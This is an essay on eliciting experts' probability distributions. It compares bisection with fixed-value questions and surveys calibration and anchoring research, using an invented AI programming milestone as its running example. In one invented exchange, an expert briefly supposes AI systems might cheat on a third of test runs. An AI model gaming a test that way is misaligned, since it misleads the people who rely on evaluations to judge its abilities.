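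Bisection doesn't always stop at the quartiles. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two weather forecasters who used it for seven percentiles, from the 12.5th to the 87.5th. This takes one round of splits beyond the quartiles, far fewer than the ten in the manual's warning.

If the questions stop at the quartiles, half the probability lies outside them, and someone has to decide how to spread it. Dstl fits a standard curve to the answers. In one of its examples, the expert gives a median of 30% and quartiles of 20% and 35%, and the best fit is a normal distribution with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11%. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its quartiles are at about 22% and 36%, whereas the expert's lower quartile was further from the median than the upper one. Its 5th and 95th percentiles, about 11% and 47%, come from the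 shape of the curve. Dstl's elicitor then shows the fitted curve to the expert and asks why the quantity is unlikely to be as low or as high as these two values. All the curves Dstl lists eventually reach a probability of 1, so when the forecast is for the date of a milestone, they don't allow for the possibility that it never happens.

### Why three fractiles can hide a central bias

Three fractiles are convenient because an analyst can treat the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the only possible outcomes, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, as a rough substitute for a normal distribution. But Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that three values can look consistent and still represent the expert's judgment poorly.

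Any three values in the right order lie on some rising curve, so three fractiles can be consistent with each other and still be biased. Suppose an expert's knowledge supports a 10th percentile of 2027, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2038, but the expert says 2028, 2029 and 2031. These answers are consistent, but their range is too narrow. The elicitor can detect this central bias only by comparing them with answers obtained by a different method. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend a longer interview even when the analyst needs only three values, which the analyst can read from the finished curve.

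The inside/outside check can miss a central bias too. In the manual's sample interview, the marketing man gives a median of 1,200 machines and quartiles of 1,000 and 1,400. When the interviewer asks whether he would rather bet inside or outside the quartiles, he says the two bets are about the same. But the interviewer has been plotting his answers, and those from the interval technique make a much steeper curve than his earlier ones from the wheel. When they return to the wheel, he gives sales below 1,000 a probability of 35%, although a lower quartile of 1,000 implies 25%.

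### The invented milestone

For the milestone, the whole range runs from today to "never". The elicitor starts with two easy questions and then closes in on the median:

| One bet | The other bet | The expert prefers |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | After 2026, or never | After 2026, or never |
| By the end of 2032 | After 2032, or never | By the end of 2032 |
| By the end of 2028 | After 2028, or never | Either |
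| By the end of 2027 | In 2028 | Either |
| In 2029 | After 2029, or never | Either |

The expert's median is the end of 2028, and the quartiles are the ends of 2027 and 2029. To check the quartiles, the elicitor offers a choice between a bet on "2028 or 2029" and a bet on "by the end of 2027, after 2029, or never". The expert is indifferent, which is consistent with the quartiles because they give each bet a 50% chance of winning.

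A bet on "after 2029, or never" is easy to settle because it wins if the milestone has not happened by the end of 2029. A bet on "never" alone could not pay out, because the milestone might still happen the next day.

Suppose the elicitor says only "after 2029", and the expert leaves out "never", which they give a 5% chance. The time after 2028 then has 45% of the probability instead of 50%, and the expert splits it into two parts of 22.5%. The supposed upper quartile is at 0.725 on the full curve, about five weeks before the end of 2029 if the probability is spread evenly across that year.

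The error is small for this expert, but it would be serious for the invented sceptic, who gives "never" a 60% chance. With "never" included, the sceptic has no median, so the interval technique stops at the first step. The sceptic does have a lower quartile, because the curve passes 0.25 as it rises to 0.4. The elicitor can find this quartile with a wheel held at 25%.

### Two curves from one expert

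The first invented expert has now given two sets of probabilities for the same milestone:

| | By the end of 2027 | In 2028 or 2029 | After 2029, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Interval technique | 25% | 50% | 25% |

According to the wheel's figures, "outside" is more than twice as likely as "inside", but the expert was indifferent between them. At least one set of answers therefore misstates the expert's beliefs.

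Staël von Holstein and Matheson would suspect the quartiles first, because in their experience the interval technique often puts them too close to the middle. They would show the expert the discrepancy and work towards a consistent set of answers. The elicitor could set the wheel to 40%, halfway between 30% and 50%, and ask the expert to choose between betting on the wheel and betting that the milestone will happen in 2028 or 2029. If the expert prefers the wheel, the quartiles are too close together, and if the expert prefers the milestone, the earlier wheel answers need revision.

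## Which method gives more accurate distributions?

The milestone will happen at most once, so its outcome can't show which of the invented expert's two curves was better. Researchers instead compare the methods on quantities whose true values they know or will soon learn, and collect enough answers to see how often the true values fall where people expected. Fixed values give more accurate distributions in several of these comparisons, but how much more accurate depends on the part of the curve and on how people answer.

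*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested nearly the same choice that an elicitor with a wheel faces. Participants either supplied values by comparing the uncertain quantity with a wheel held at a fixed probability, or supplied cumulative probabilities for fixed values. The fixed-value method showed a "slight but consistent superiority" in the monotonicity, accuracy and precision of the estimated fractiles. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

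Monotonicity means the cumulative curve never falls as the value rises. An expert breaks this rule by giving the milestone a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2028 but only a 55% chance by the end of 2029, or by naming an earlier date for the upper quartile than for the median. An elicitor who is plotting the answers can spot the mistake at once.

The result agrees with Staël von Holstein and Matheson, who thirty years earlier had judged the fixed-fractile wheel less effective in their interviews. But the advantage is slight, so an elicitor who has a reason to fix the probability, such as checking earlier answers, loses little accuracy by doing so.

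### How to count surprises

The surprise index is the percentage of true values that fall outside two outer fractiles, usually the 1st and 99th percentiles:

surprise index = 100 × (true values below the lower fractile + true values above the upper one) / number of distributions

Suppose a forecaster gives 1st and 99th percentiles for 50 quantities. Six true values turn out to be below the 1st percentile and nine above the 99th, so the surprise index is 100 × 15/50 = 30%. It should be about 2%, or one quantity in 50. For the 5th and 95th percentiles the target is 10%, so two indexes are comparable only if they use the same percentiles. Researchers also count how many true values fall between the quartiles, where the target is 50%.

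In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard business students for distributions of various unknown quantities. The true values fell outside the students' 1st to 99th percentile ranges 42.6% of the time, against a target of 2%.

People who answer fixed-value questions don't state a 1st or 99th percentile, so Fujii, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions*, included the true value among the fixed values. Suppose the true answer is 40%, and a student gives odds of 20 to 1 that it is below 40%. The student's cumulative probability at the true value is then 20/21, or about 0.95. This places the true value above the student's upper quartile but below the 99th percentile, so it doesn't count as a surprise. It would count as one if the student had given odds of more than 99 to 1, because the true value would then be above the 99th percentile.

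### Students guessing percentages

Fujii and colleagues gave questionnaires to 66 psychology undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of California's population that lived in Los Angeles County in 1970. The researchers chose 20 questions with answers spread evenly from near 0% to near 100%, and later dropped two for ambiguous wording.

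Students in the fractile groups gave the percentages that matched five cumulative probabilities (0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99), and the questionnaire expressed these probabilities as odds. Students in the odds groups saw five percentages for each question, said whether the true percentage was more likely to be above or below each one, and gave their odds. The researchers also wrote two versions of each question, one about a share and the other about the remainder, so most of the results below are ranges.

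| Where the true value fell | Target | Fractiles | Odds at fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the 1st and 99th percentiles, all questions | 2% | 33% | 4–6% |
| Between the quartiles, all questions | 50% | 35% | 26–32% |
| Outside the 1st and 99th percentiles, true answers of 40–60% | 2% | 29–30% | 4–7% |
| Between the quartiles, true answers of 40–60% | 50% | 52% | 33–34% |
| Outside the 1st and 99th percentiles, true answers within 10 points of 0% or 100% | 2% | 59–65% | 4–5% |
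| Between the quartiles, true answers within 10 points of 0% or 100% | 50% | 10–17% | 25–29% |

Fixed values do much better if surprises are the only measure, but Fujii and colleagues point out that one habit, avoiding extreme answers, could explain both figures. In the fractile groups, an extreme answer is a very high or very low percentage, so students who avoid those put the 1st and 99th percentiles too close together. In the odds groups, an extreme answer is something like 99 to 1, and students who never give odds that extreme can't be surprised, however little they know. For example, someone who gave even odds every time would have a surprise index of zero even though their curve would be useless.

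In the middle of the curve, the truth fell between the quartiles even less often for the odds groups than for the fractile groups. The truth can fall there only if a student gives it odds of 3 to 1 or less, and students seldom chose small odds, particularly between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. Fujii and colleagues suggest training people to use small odds, or asking for probabilities instead. In an earlier experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, more true values fell between the quartiles when people gave probabilities than when they gave odds, but with probabilities too many did. A wheel may avoid the problem with small odds, since a sector of 55% or 60% is as easy to set as one of 90%.

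Some of the surprises come from distributions that are in the wrong place rather than too narrow. Students in all groups tended to guess too high when the true percentage was low and too low when it was high. If the truth is 95% and a student's distribution runs from 50% to 90%, the truth falls outside it even though the distribution is wide. Fujii and colleagues found that the fractile groups' distributions were often nearly flat over a wide range, and they doubt that "too tight" describes them well. But a bias towards 50% can't explain the surprises when the truth was near 50%. In those cases, the fractile groups' quartiles were about right and their outer percentiles were much too close together.

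The paired questions also produced inconsistent medians. If one version asks what share of a population lives in a county and the other asks what share lives elsewhere, the two medians should add up to 100%. On one question, the fractile groups' medians were 51% and 32%, which add up to 83%. The average discrepancy across all questions was about 8 percentage points for fractiles and 4 for odds. Asking both versions and combining the answers might cancel this error for percentages, but a question about a date has no complementary version.

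### One range or two end points?

People often state a range and say how sure they are of it. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that such ranges contain the truth much less often than people claim. They also found that the wording matters a great deal. They compared three ways of asking:

- **A range.** People give an early and a late date that they are 80% sure lie on either side of the event.
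- **Two end points.** One question asks for a date that people are 90% sure the event came after, and a separate question asks for a date that they are 90% sure it came before.
- **Three points.** The same two questions, plus one for the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after.

All three ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles (assuming the range leaves 10% on each side), so the truth should fall between them 80% of the time. People were more overconfident when they gave a single range than when they gave two end points. The essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* cites an experiment in which the 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time with a range and 57% with two end points. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people draw on more evidence when they have to produce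 several estimates. An elicitor who wants an early and a late date for the milestone should therefore ask for them separately, although 57% is still well short of 80%.

Soll and Klayman found that in some cases intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a correct 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the best guess. An interval 40% as wide extends 0.51 standard deviations to each side and contains the true value about 39% of the time.

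Fixed values can produce an interval too. In Haran's dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, people saw the whole range of possible answers divided into bins and gave each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. This is close to the chips that some elicitors use in SHELF. The same people also gave 90% intervals and 5th and 95th percentiles. The intervals from the bins contained the truth significantly more often than those from either of the other methods.

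Hit rates favour wide intervals, though, and an interval from 1900 to 2100 would contain almost any date in an almanac quiz. People can also infer from the bins which answers the researcher considers possible. If an elicitor offered bins up to 2100 for the milestone, an expert might put some probability on decades they would not otherwise have considered. That may correct an oversight, or it may just widen the distribution.

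*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for intervals that would contain an unknown quantity, such as the population of Spain, with a given confidence, for example 90%. When they later asked the same people how likely those intervals were to contain the true value, people gave much lower probabilities, for example 50%. The second question is a fixed-value one, because the interval is given and the person supplies the probability.

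The later answer also seems closer to the truth. *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. For the milestone, an elicitor who has obtained a 5th and a 95th percentile could then use the wheel to find the expert's probability that the milestone will fall between those two dates. An answer far below 90% would show that the interval is too narrow, or that the expert does not believe it.

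The 39% and 57% above may also reflect how people read a request for a range as much as what they believe. Mandelkern's co-authored essay contrasts intervals with a test in which people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, and the researcher checks how many of the answers with 90% confidence were correct. Soll and Klayman likewise found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers. One commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* adds that, to their knowledge, most interval studies don't pay people in a way that makes honest intervals the most profitable. People who want to sound informative may give a narrower range than they believe is right.

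### Would the expert give the same answer again?

Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's answers to the same question agree on different occasions. An unreliable answer can make a distribution look overconfident even when the person's intervals have the right width on average.

Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals should extend 1.28 standard deviations to each side, but half the time the forecaster makes them half as wide as they should be, and the other half one and a half times as wide. The narrow intervals contain the truth about 48% of the time and the wide ones about 95%, which averages 71%. The average falls below 80% because most of the probability is near the middle, so widening an interval adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes.

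Soll and Klayman show that this kind of variation can contribute to overconfidence, but they conclude that the main cause is intervals that are systematically too narrow. Asking an expert again and averaging the answers would reduce the variation without widening the intervals. An expert can also give the same narrow interval every month, so high reliability isn't evidence of accuracy.

Reliability also matters when an elicitor compares two methods on one expert. The invented expert gave the milestone a 35% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 with the wheel, and 25% with the interval technique. If the expert would have answered 27% to the same wheel question a week later, most of the gap could be ordinary variation. Staël von Holstein's inconsistent answers to the computer program suggest that variation this large is plausible, at least away from the median. Repeating an earlier question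 towards the end of the interview gives a rough idea of how much the expert's answers vary, although an expert who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

### Forecasters who learn the answer the next day

The best results for a fixed-fractile method come from weather forecasters. Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, report experiments at the US National Weather Service's offices in Denver and Milwaukee. Four forecasters in Denver forecast high and low temperatures 12 to 24 hours ahead between August 1972 and March 1973, and five in Milwaukee forecast them 12 to 36 hours ahead between October 1974 and July 1975.

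Two forecasters in Denver and three in Milwaukee used the interval technique to find the median, the quartiles, and the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles. The observed temperatures fell remarkably close to where they should have:

| Where the temperature fell | Target | Denver | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower quartile | 25% | 25.8% | 18.1% |
| Between the quartiles | 50% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
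| Above the upper quartile | 25% | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| Below the 12.5th percentile | 12.5% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| Between the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles | 75% | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Above the 87.5th percentile | 12.5% | 15.9% | 12.5% |

Murphy and Winkler recorded temperatures to the nearest degree and counted an interval's end points as inside it, which effectively made each interval up to a degree wider. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of about 5°F, so this widening could raise the share of temperatures between the quartiles from 50% to about 56%. Even allowing for this, the forecasters did far better than the students.

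Because wide intervals alone would not have made these forecasts useful, Murphy and Winkler also looked at precision, meaning how close the individual forecasts were to the observed temperatures. In Denver, the median forecast was off by an average of 3.8°F for both highs and lows. The monthly medians of the previous five years were off by 9.8°F for highs and 8.1°F for lows.

In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, their 1974 report on Denver, Murphy and Winkler say they wanted to compare the interval technique with fixed-width intervals. The other two forecasters in each city estimated a median and then gave probabilities for intervals of 5°F and 9°F centred on it. Murphy and Winkler conclude from the two experiments that the forecasters could produce reliable and precise interval forecasts.

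However, the design is a weak test of which method is better. Each forecaster used only one method and each group had only two or three people, so a difference in results could come from the forecasters rather than the methods. The fixed-width method was also partly a fixed-fractile one because it began with a median.

The temperature forecasts show that people can split a range accurately, including when they split it once more after the quartiles. The forecasters did this from written instructions, without an elicitor present. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's warning that the interval technique puts quartiles too close together therefore doesn't hold for everyone. It also didn't hold for Fujii and colleagues' students when the true percentage was near the middle, though their quartiles were poor elsewhere.

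The forecasters had unusual advantages. They had been forecasting the weather for an average of 26 years in Denver and about 10 in Milwaukee, and had given probabilities of rain for more than five years in both cities. They saw the result of every forecast within a day or two. They also gave no percentiles more extreme than the 12.5th and 87.5th, so the experiments did not test the 1st and 99th, where the students did worst.

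### From almanacs and thermometers to milestones

An expert on AI gets few chances to learn from results like these. A forecast for 2029 brings no feedback until then, when the expert may be working with different systems and evidence. AI milestones also have no equivalent of the last five years' temperatures for the month, so an elicitor can't easily check a forecast against a sensible default.

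Replacing students with experts probably won't remove the overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for intervals about both the IT industry and the university. Each group was expert on one topic and inexperienced on the other. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, and these effects offset each other, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An AI researcher may therefore give a better median than an outsider, but the true value may be just as likely to fall outside the researcher's 90% interval.

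Almanac questions differ from milestones in other ways. A percentage has a floor, a ceiling and an obvious midpoint, so the pull towards 50% that produced many of the students' surprises has no direct equivalent for dates. The answer to an almanac question also already exists. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues contrast a coin flip, which people see as one of many possible flips, with Mozart's birth date, which they see as a unique fact they may not know. The date of a milestone can be uncertain in both ways, because an expert may not know what a laboratory has already built, and funding, laws and accidents can still change the date. A milestone may also never happen, and none of the experiments included a quantity that might never have a value.

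The tendency behind the odds groups' low surprise index may carry over to the milestone better than the index's exact value. People who avoid extreme answers will put the milestone's 1st and 99th percentiles too close together, so an elicitor who fixes the probabilities risks too little spread in the tails. They will also give probabilities that are too moderate for very early and very late dates, so fixing the dates risks too much spread there. If a decision depends on being ready for an unexpectedly early date, too little spread is usually the more dangerous mistake. Between the quartiles, the experiments give much less reason to prefer either method.

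Surveys of AI researchers already get different dates from the two framings, but nobody can say which is more accurate until enough of the milestones have arrived or the dates have passed. The milestones also aren't independent tests, so settling the question will take longer than a simple count of them suggests. If AI progresses faster than experts expected, dozens of milestones may arrive before their 1st percentiles, but these would all reflect one mistake about the pace of progress.

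A more informative experiment would recruit people like the scientists and engineers in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992), which compared bisection with fixed values in a formal elicitation. Each expert would use both methods on many quantities from their own field, some with answers due within months and others within years. Half the experts would start with dates and half with probabilities, to separate the effect of the method from that of the order.

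## How do anchors distort the answers, and what reduces them?

An anchor is a number that people already have in mind when they make an estimate, such as last year's sales, a figure in a business plan, or the first date the elicitor mentions. People tend to adjust too little from it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson expect anchoring in almost every interview, though they see nothing wrong with starting from an available number, since it would be foolish to ignore it.

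Anchoring can shift the whole distribution up or down, which Staël von Holstein and Matheson call a displacement bias. It can also pull the outer fractiles towards the centre, which is the central bias. A simple model produces both. Suppose an expert's knowledge supports a value x for some fractile, but the expert starts from an anchor A and covers only a share k of the distance:

answer = A + k(x − A)

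Take the expert in the earlier example of a central bias, whose knowledge supports the dates in the first row below, and let k be two thirds. Rounded to whole years, the answers are:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 2027 | 2029 | 2038 |
| Anchor at 2047 | 2034 | 2035 | 2041 |
| Anchor at the expert's own median | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |

The anchors at the median and at 2047 both narrow the distribution, and the one at 2047 also makes the median six years too late. Real people may not adjust every fractile by the same share, though. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, point out that an anchor far outside someone's distribution could widen it by stretching it towards the anchor.

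### What have experiments found?

In a classic experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the resulting number. People then estimated the percentage. Those who got a 10 typically said 25%, and those who got a 65 said 45%. The 55-point difference between the anchors moved the estimates by 20 points, even though the anchors were unrelated to the true percentage.

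O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports an experiment that is closer to an elicitor's work. He told participants in his training courses that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had answered the religion question in the 2011 census, and that 33.2 million of them were Christian. He then asked for the probability that more than 8 million of the other 18.8 million were Muslims, and the probability that more than 2 million were. Each participant saw the two questions in random order and could not revise the first answer. About 90 people answered in each order, over ten courses in four years.

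People who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. This held within every course, apart from one reversal. O'Hagan admits that his participants were not a proper random sample, but he randomised the order within each course, and such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

O'Hagan asked fixed-value questions, so the questions themselves supplied the anchor. An elicitor who asks for the probability of reaching the milestone by fixed dates also has to name those dates. If the effect carries over, an expert who first hears "by the end of 2040" will give lower probabilities for both 2027 and 2040 than one who first hears "by the end of 2027". A fixed-fractile question contains no date, but the expert's own first answer can become the anchor.

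Holm and colleagues tested whether anchors also change the width of a distribution. They asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a night in a four-star double room in central Rome. Most participants first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor of either $134 or $546. These were the lowest and highest real prices for that night, but the participants didn't know this. Some then gave the average as a single number, while others drew the distribution of prices as a histogram. A control group drew the histogram without an anchor.

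| | No anchor | Anchor of $134 | Anchor of $546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, given as one number | – | $292 | $481 |
| Average price, from the histogram | $363 | $339 | $418 |
| Standard deviation of the histogram | $151 | $141 | $134 |

The anchors moved the single numbers $189 apart but the histogram averages only about $80 apart, a 58% smaller effect. Asking for a whole distribution may therefore reduce anchoring by itself, possibly because a histogram resembles the anchor less than a single price does.

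The histograms were 7% narrower after the low anchor and 11% narrower after the high one, but three things weaken this as evidence of a central bias. First, Holm and colleagues had not planned to compare standard deviations, and the measure they registered in advance, the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell only after the high anchor. Second, the histograms described how prices vary from room to room, whereas a milestone's curve describes uncertainty about a single date. Third, the simple model predicts more narrowing. Anchors $412 apart moved the averages by 19% of that distance, so under that model the histograms should also have become 19% narrower.

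An anchor can also help by accident. The low anchor improved the answers because the control group guessed above the real average price of $279.50.

### Where do anchors enter an interview?

- **The first value named.** The end of 2027 would be a poor first date for someone who has read a lot of forecasts for 2027. After the first value, Staël von Holstein and Matheson move between values without a pattern, so the successive dates shouldn't all pull the same way.
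- **A median asked for early.** Experts usually treat the median as their best single forecast and work outwards from it. The invented expert's answers fit this. With straight lines between the wheel answers, the upper quartile comes two and a half years after the median, but with the interval technique it came only one year after.
- **The scale.** An elicitor who marks an axis in millions of dollars when the answer is likely to be in billions will usually get an underestimate. The expert should choose the units, and for a date also how far the axis runs, since an axis that ends in 2035 suggests an earlier answer than one that ends in 2100. The years offered in a survey question can have the same effect.
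- **The wheel's starting position.** An orange sector of 20% could hold the expert's answer down. The two easy opening questions, one with a sector much too small and one with a sector much too large, help here because the expert approaches the answer from both sides.
- **Equal chances.** "Fifty-fifty" is a natural starting point when an event either happens or doesn't. With more categories, people drift towards equal shares. O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, and participants gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7%. When he split that category in two, the parts added up to 10.4%, though the sample was small.
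- **A plan or a published forecast.** The expert brings this anchor along, so the elicitor can't avoid it by careful wording.

The elicitor also keeps the plotted answers out of sight, because the expert might try to fit later answers to them.

### Explaining an outcome that hasn't happened

Psychologists disagree about why anchors work, and the best remedy depends on the reason. Holm and colleagues list four explanations. People may adjust from the anchor but stop too soon, in which case a second starting point on the other side should help. The anchor may bring to mind facts that agree with it, and the expert then needs help recalling others. A low anchor may make other numbers feel large, which is a reason to use a scale the expert knows well. Or people may take the anchor as a hint, in which case the elicitor should avoid giving numbers or explain that they carry no information.

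Staël von Holstein and Matheson's general remedy is for the elicitor to ask the expert, before the encoding starts, to suppose that an extreme outcome has occurred and explain how it came about. In their experience, people find this fairly easy once someone tells them, even hypothetically, that the outcome is a fact. The explanation brings up knowledge the expert wasn't using and assumptions nobody had stated. The elicitor then asks for the probability of an outcome beyond the extremes.

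In an invented exchange about the milestone, the elicitor asks for a date so early that it would surprise the expert, who says spring 2027. The elicitor then says, "It's May 2027, and the panel has just announced that a system passed. What happened?" The expert supposes that a laboratory had been quietly training a system on month-long projects since 2026, and that the panel's tasks turned out to be much better documented than most real code.

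For the late end, the expert picks 2040. "Then it's January 2041, and no system has ever passed. Why not?" The expert finds this hard to imagine at first, then suggests that governments restricted training for years after a serious accident. "Or the systems could do the work but cheated on one run in three, so they never reached 80%. Or the panel ran out of money in 2033 and nobody was testing."

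The last suggestion has little to do with AI. The expert had assumed that the panel would exist for as long as it took, and the two of them now have to decide what happens to the milestone if it doesn't. They also have three reasons for a late date or "never" to consider when they use the wheel.

Here the expert chose both dates, whereas in the manual the interviewer proposes the extreme values. O'Hagan's census experiment suggests that these values could themselves become anchors. Proposing both a low and a high value should limit the distortion.

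People also judge an event more likely when a coherent story leads up to it, even if the story needs several unlikely steps, as Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn. An expert who spends ten minutes considering an accident and one minute considering an early success may then expect a delay, so the elicitor should give both sides similar time.

### Similar past cases

The elicitor can ask the expert for other relevant values, or supply one that would move the estimate away from the anchor. The average of a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, is particularly useful. For the maintenance cost of a new aircraft, this would be the average maintenance cost of comparable aircraft.

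People tend to neglect such averages when they have more specific information. The report *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment about a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that 70 of the group were engineers, and others that 30 were. Without further information, they gave a random member a 70% or 30% chance, respectively, of being an engineer. But after reading about Dick, a capable, well-liked, married 30-year-old, both sets of participants said 50%, although the description contained nothing about his profession.

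An AI researcher who has just watched a new system finish a difficult project could make the same mistake. Staël von Holstein and Matheson would ask what date the researcher would have given before seeing it, and how much one result should change that date. When a reference class exists, they also ask how well the expert's specific information predicts differences within the class. If it predicts them poorly, the estimate should move towards the average. They describe this rule in words, but it can also be a formula:

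estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is 1 if the specific information predicts perfectly and 0 if it is worthless. Suppose the researcher's intuitive estimate is 24 months, similar milestones took 60 months on average, and r is 0.5. The adjusted estimate is then 42 months.

It is hard to decide what counts as similar. One expert might choose tests that AI systems mastered within two years, and another might choose technologies that engineers promised for decades. Staël von Holstein and Matheson concede that long-term forecasts may have no suitable class. In that case, they suggest that the expert imagine a colleague who knows the field in general but lacks the specific information, and use that colleague's estimate in place of the average.

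### Which question should come first?

Most procedures have the expert think about the extremes before giving a best estimate, but they differ on when to ask for the median. Sources also differ on the order SHELF uses. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes it differently from O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF. The preprint also describes IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts answer twice, with a discussion in between.

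| Procedure | Order of questions |
|---|---|
| The Stanford Research Institute's interview | Explanations of extreme outcomes, probabilities of scattered values, then the median and quartiles |
| SHELF, according to O'Hagan | Plausible range, median, quartiles |
| SHELF, according to Hicks and colleagues | Plausible range, quartiles, median |
| IDEA | Lowest value, highest value, best guess, then confidence in the range |
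| Interval technique on its own | Median, quartiles |

Staël von Holstein and Matheson leave the median until late because it anchors later answers. O'Hagan asks for it second, after the expert has named both ends of the range, and expects the anchoring effects of the two ends to roughly cancel out. The expert also supplies all the numbers, whereas a fixed-value question introduces one from outside.

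It's doubtful that the effects of the two ends cancel when the forecast is for a milestone. If an expert's plausible range runs from next spring to 2100, its midpoint is in the 2060s, decades after the median of someone like the invented expert. The far end could then have a stronger effect than the near one. If the range includes "never", the far end isn't a date.

There is little evidence on how the order of the questions affects the answers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson refer to experiments in which people gave the median first and then put the quartiles too close to it. But Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters, who had long practice and quick feedback, also started with the median, and their quartiles were about right.

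In another comparison, O'Hagan asked participants in one course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. They gave a time that they were 95% sure would be enough and one that they were "almost sure" would be enough. The average answer to whichever question came first was about 90 minutes, and people then adjusted up or down for the other. In this small sample, the order of the questions seemed to affect the answers more than the stated percentage did. This supports SHELF's practice of using the plausible range to widen the expert's thinking without treating its ends as exact percentiles.

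According to O'Hagan, nobody can say which of the leading protocols is the most accurate. A proper test would need to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and use quantities whose true values later become known. For now, the choice of order rests mostly on the experience and reasoning of the protocols' designers.

### How well does debiasing work?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list anchoring and overconfidence among the biases that are hard to correct. Some other mistakes are easy to correct. For example, people who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone usually correct themselves when someone shows them the logic. An elicitor can't correct an anchored estimate this way, because it breaks no rule of logic.

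Early attempts at debiasing had limited success, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt find more recent results only slightly more encouraging, mainly where analysts use suitable tools. Against anchoring, they recommend avoiding anchors, using several that bias answers in different directions, and interviewing experts who start from different anchors. Against overconfidence, they recommend starting with the extremes, challenging these with imagined counterexamples, and fixing values and asking for probabilities instead of the reverse. Support for this advice is uneven, since researchers have tested fixed values in experiments, including the one by Abbas and colleagues, but some other practices rest on reports of applied work.

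Warning the expert about anchors probably isn't enough either. Tversky and Kahneman compare biased judgments to an optical illusion. A hilltop looks closer on a clear day even to a climber who knows why, but the climber can allow extra time. An expert who knows about anchoring can also correct for it, but has no good way to tell by how much.

With enough experts, an elicitor could measure the anchoring effect by copying O'Hagan's design. Half the experts would hear an early date first and half a late one, and the difference between the groups' average answers would estimate how far the first date shifted the answers. A SHELF workshop has only about four to eight experts, so ordinary disagreement among them could easily hide the effect.

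### A date the expert already knows

An expert who has often heard 2027 may place the milestone near it without much thought, while one who has often heard 2047 may feel that 2035 is a daring answer. Either date may have been a forecast of something else. If 2047 was a forecast for machines that do every task better than people, it is a poor guide to when machines will be able to do a month of programming, which should come earlier.

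A published forecast is also evidence, and an expert can reasonably move towards it if the forecasters knew something the expert didn't. The elicitor can ask what the forecast was about, when it appeared and what it was based on. An expert who can answer has grounds for giving the forecast some weight, but one who remembers only the predicted year should try to say what date they would have given without it.

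The elicitor can then ask for the strongest argument for the other date. An expert who started with 2027 in mind has to explain what could delay the milestone for twenty years, and one who started with 2047 has to explain how it could happen within months. The elicitor shouldn't let them settle on 2037 just because it is halfway between the two.

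## Why does the elicitor hide the growing curve?

Staël von Holstein and Matheson plot each answer as soon as the expert gives it, but they hide the graph from the expert. An expert who could see the dots might try to place the next one on a smooth curve through them. The answers would then be consistent with each other whether or not they matched what the expert believed.

The invented expert's wheel answers put dots at 65% for the end of 2029 and 85% for the end of 2032. A straight line between them crosses 75% in the middle of 2031. If the expert can see the dots when the elicitor asks for the upper quartile, the expert can easily read off mid-2031. The two methods would then agree, and the elicitor would never learn that the expert, without the graph, puts the upper quartile at the end of 2029.

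Some invented numbers show how much evidence the elicitor could lose. Suppose the elicitor gives an even chance that the wheel answers reflect what the expert believes. With a hidden graph, the interval technique agrees with the wheel 80% of the time if they do and 30% of the time if they don't. When the elicitor finds agreement, the probability that the wheel answers are sound rises from 50% to

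0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

When the expert can see the graph, the methods might agree 95% of the time if the wheel answers are sound and 90% of the time if they aren't. The same calculation then gives a 51% chance that the answers are sound when the methods agree, so the elicitor learns almost nothing from asking twice.

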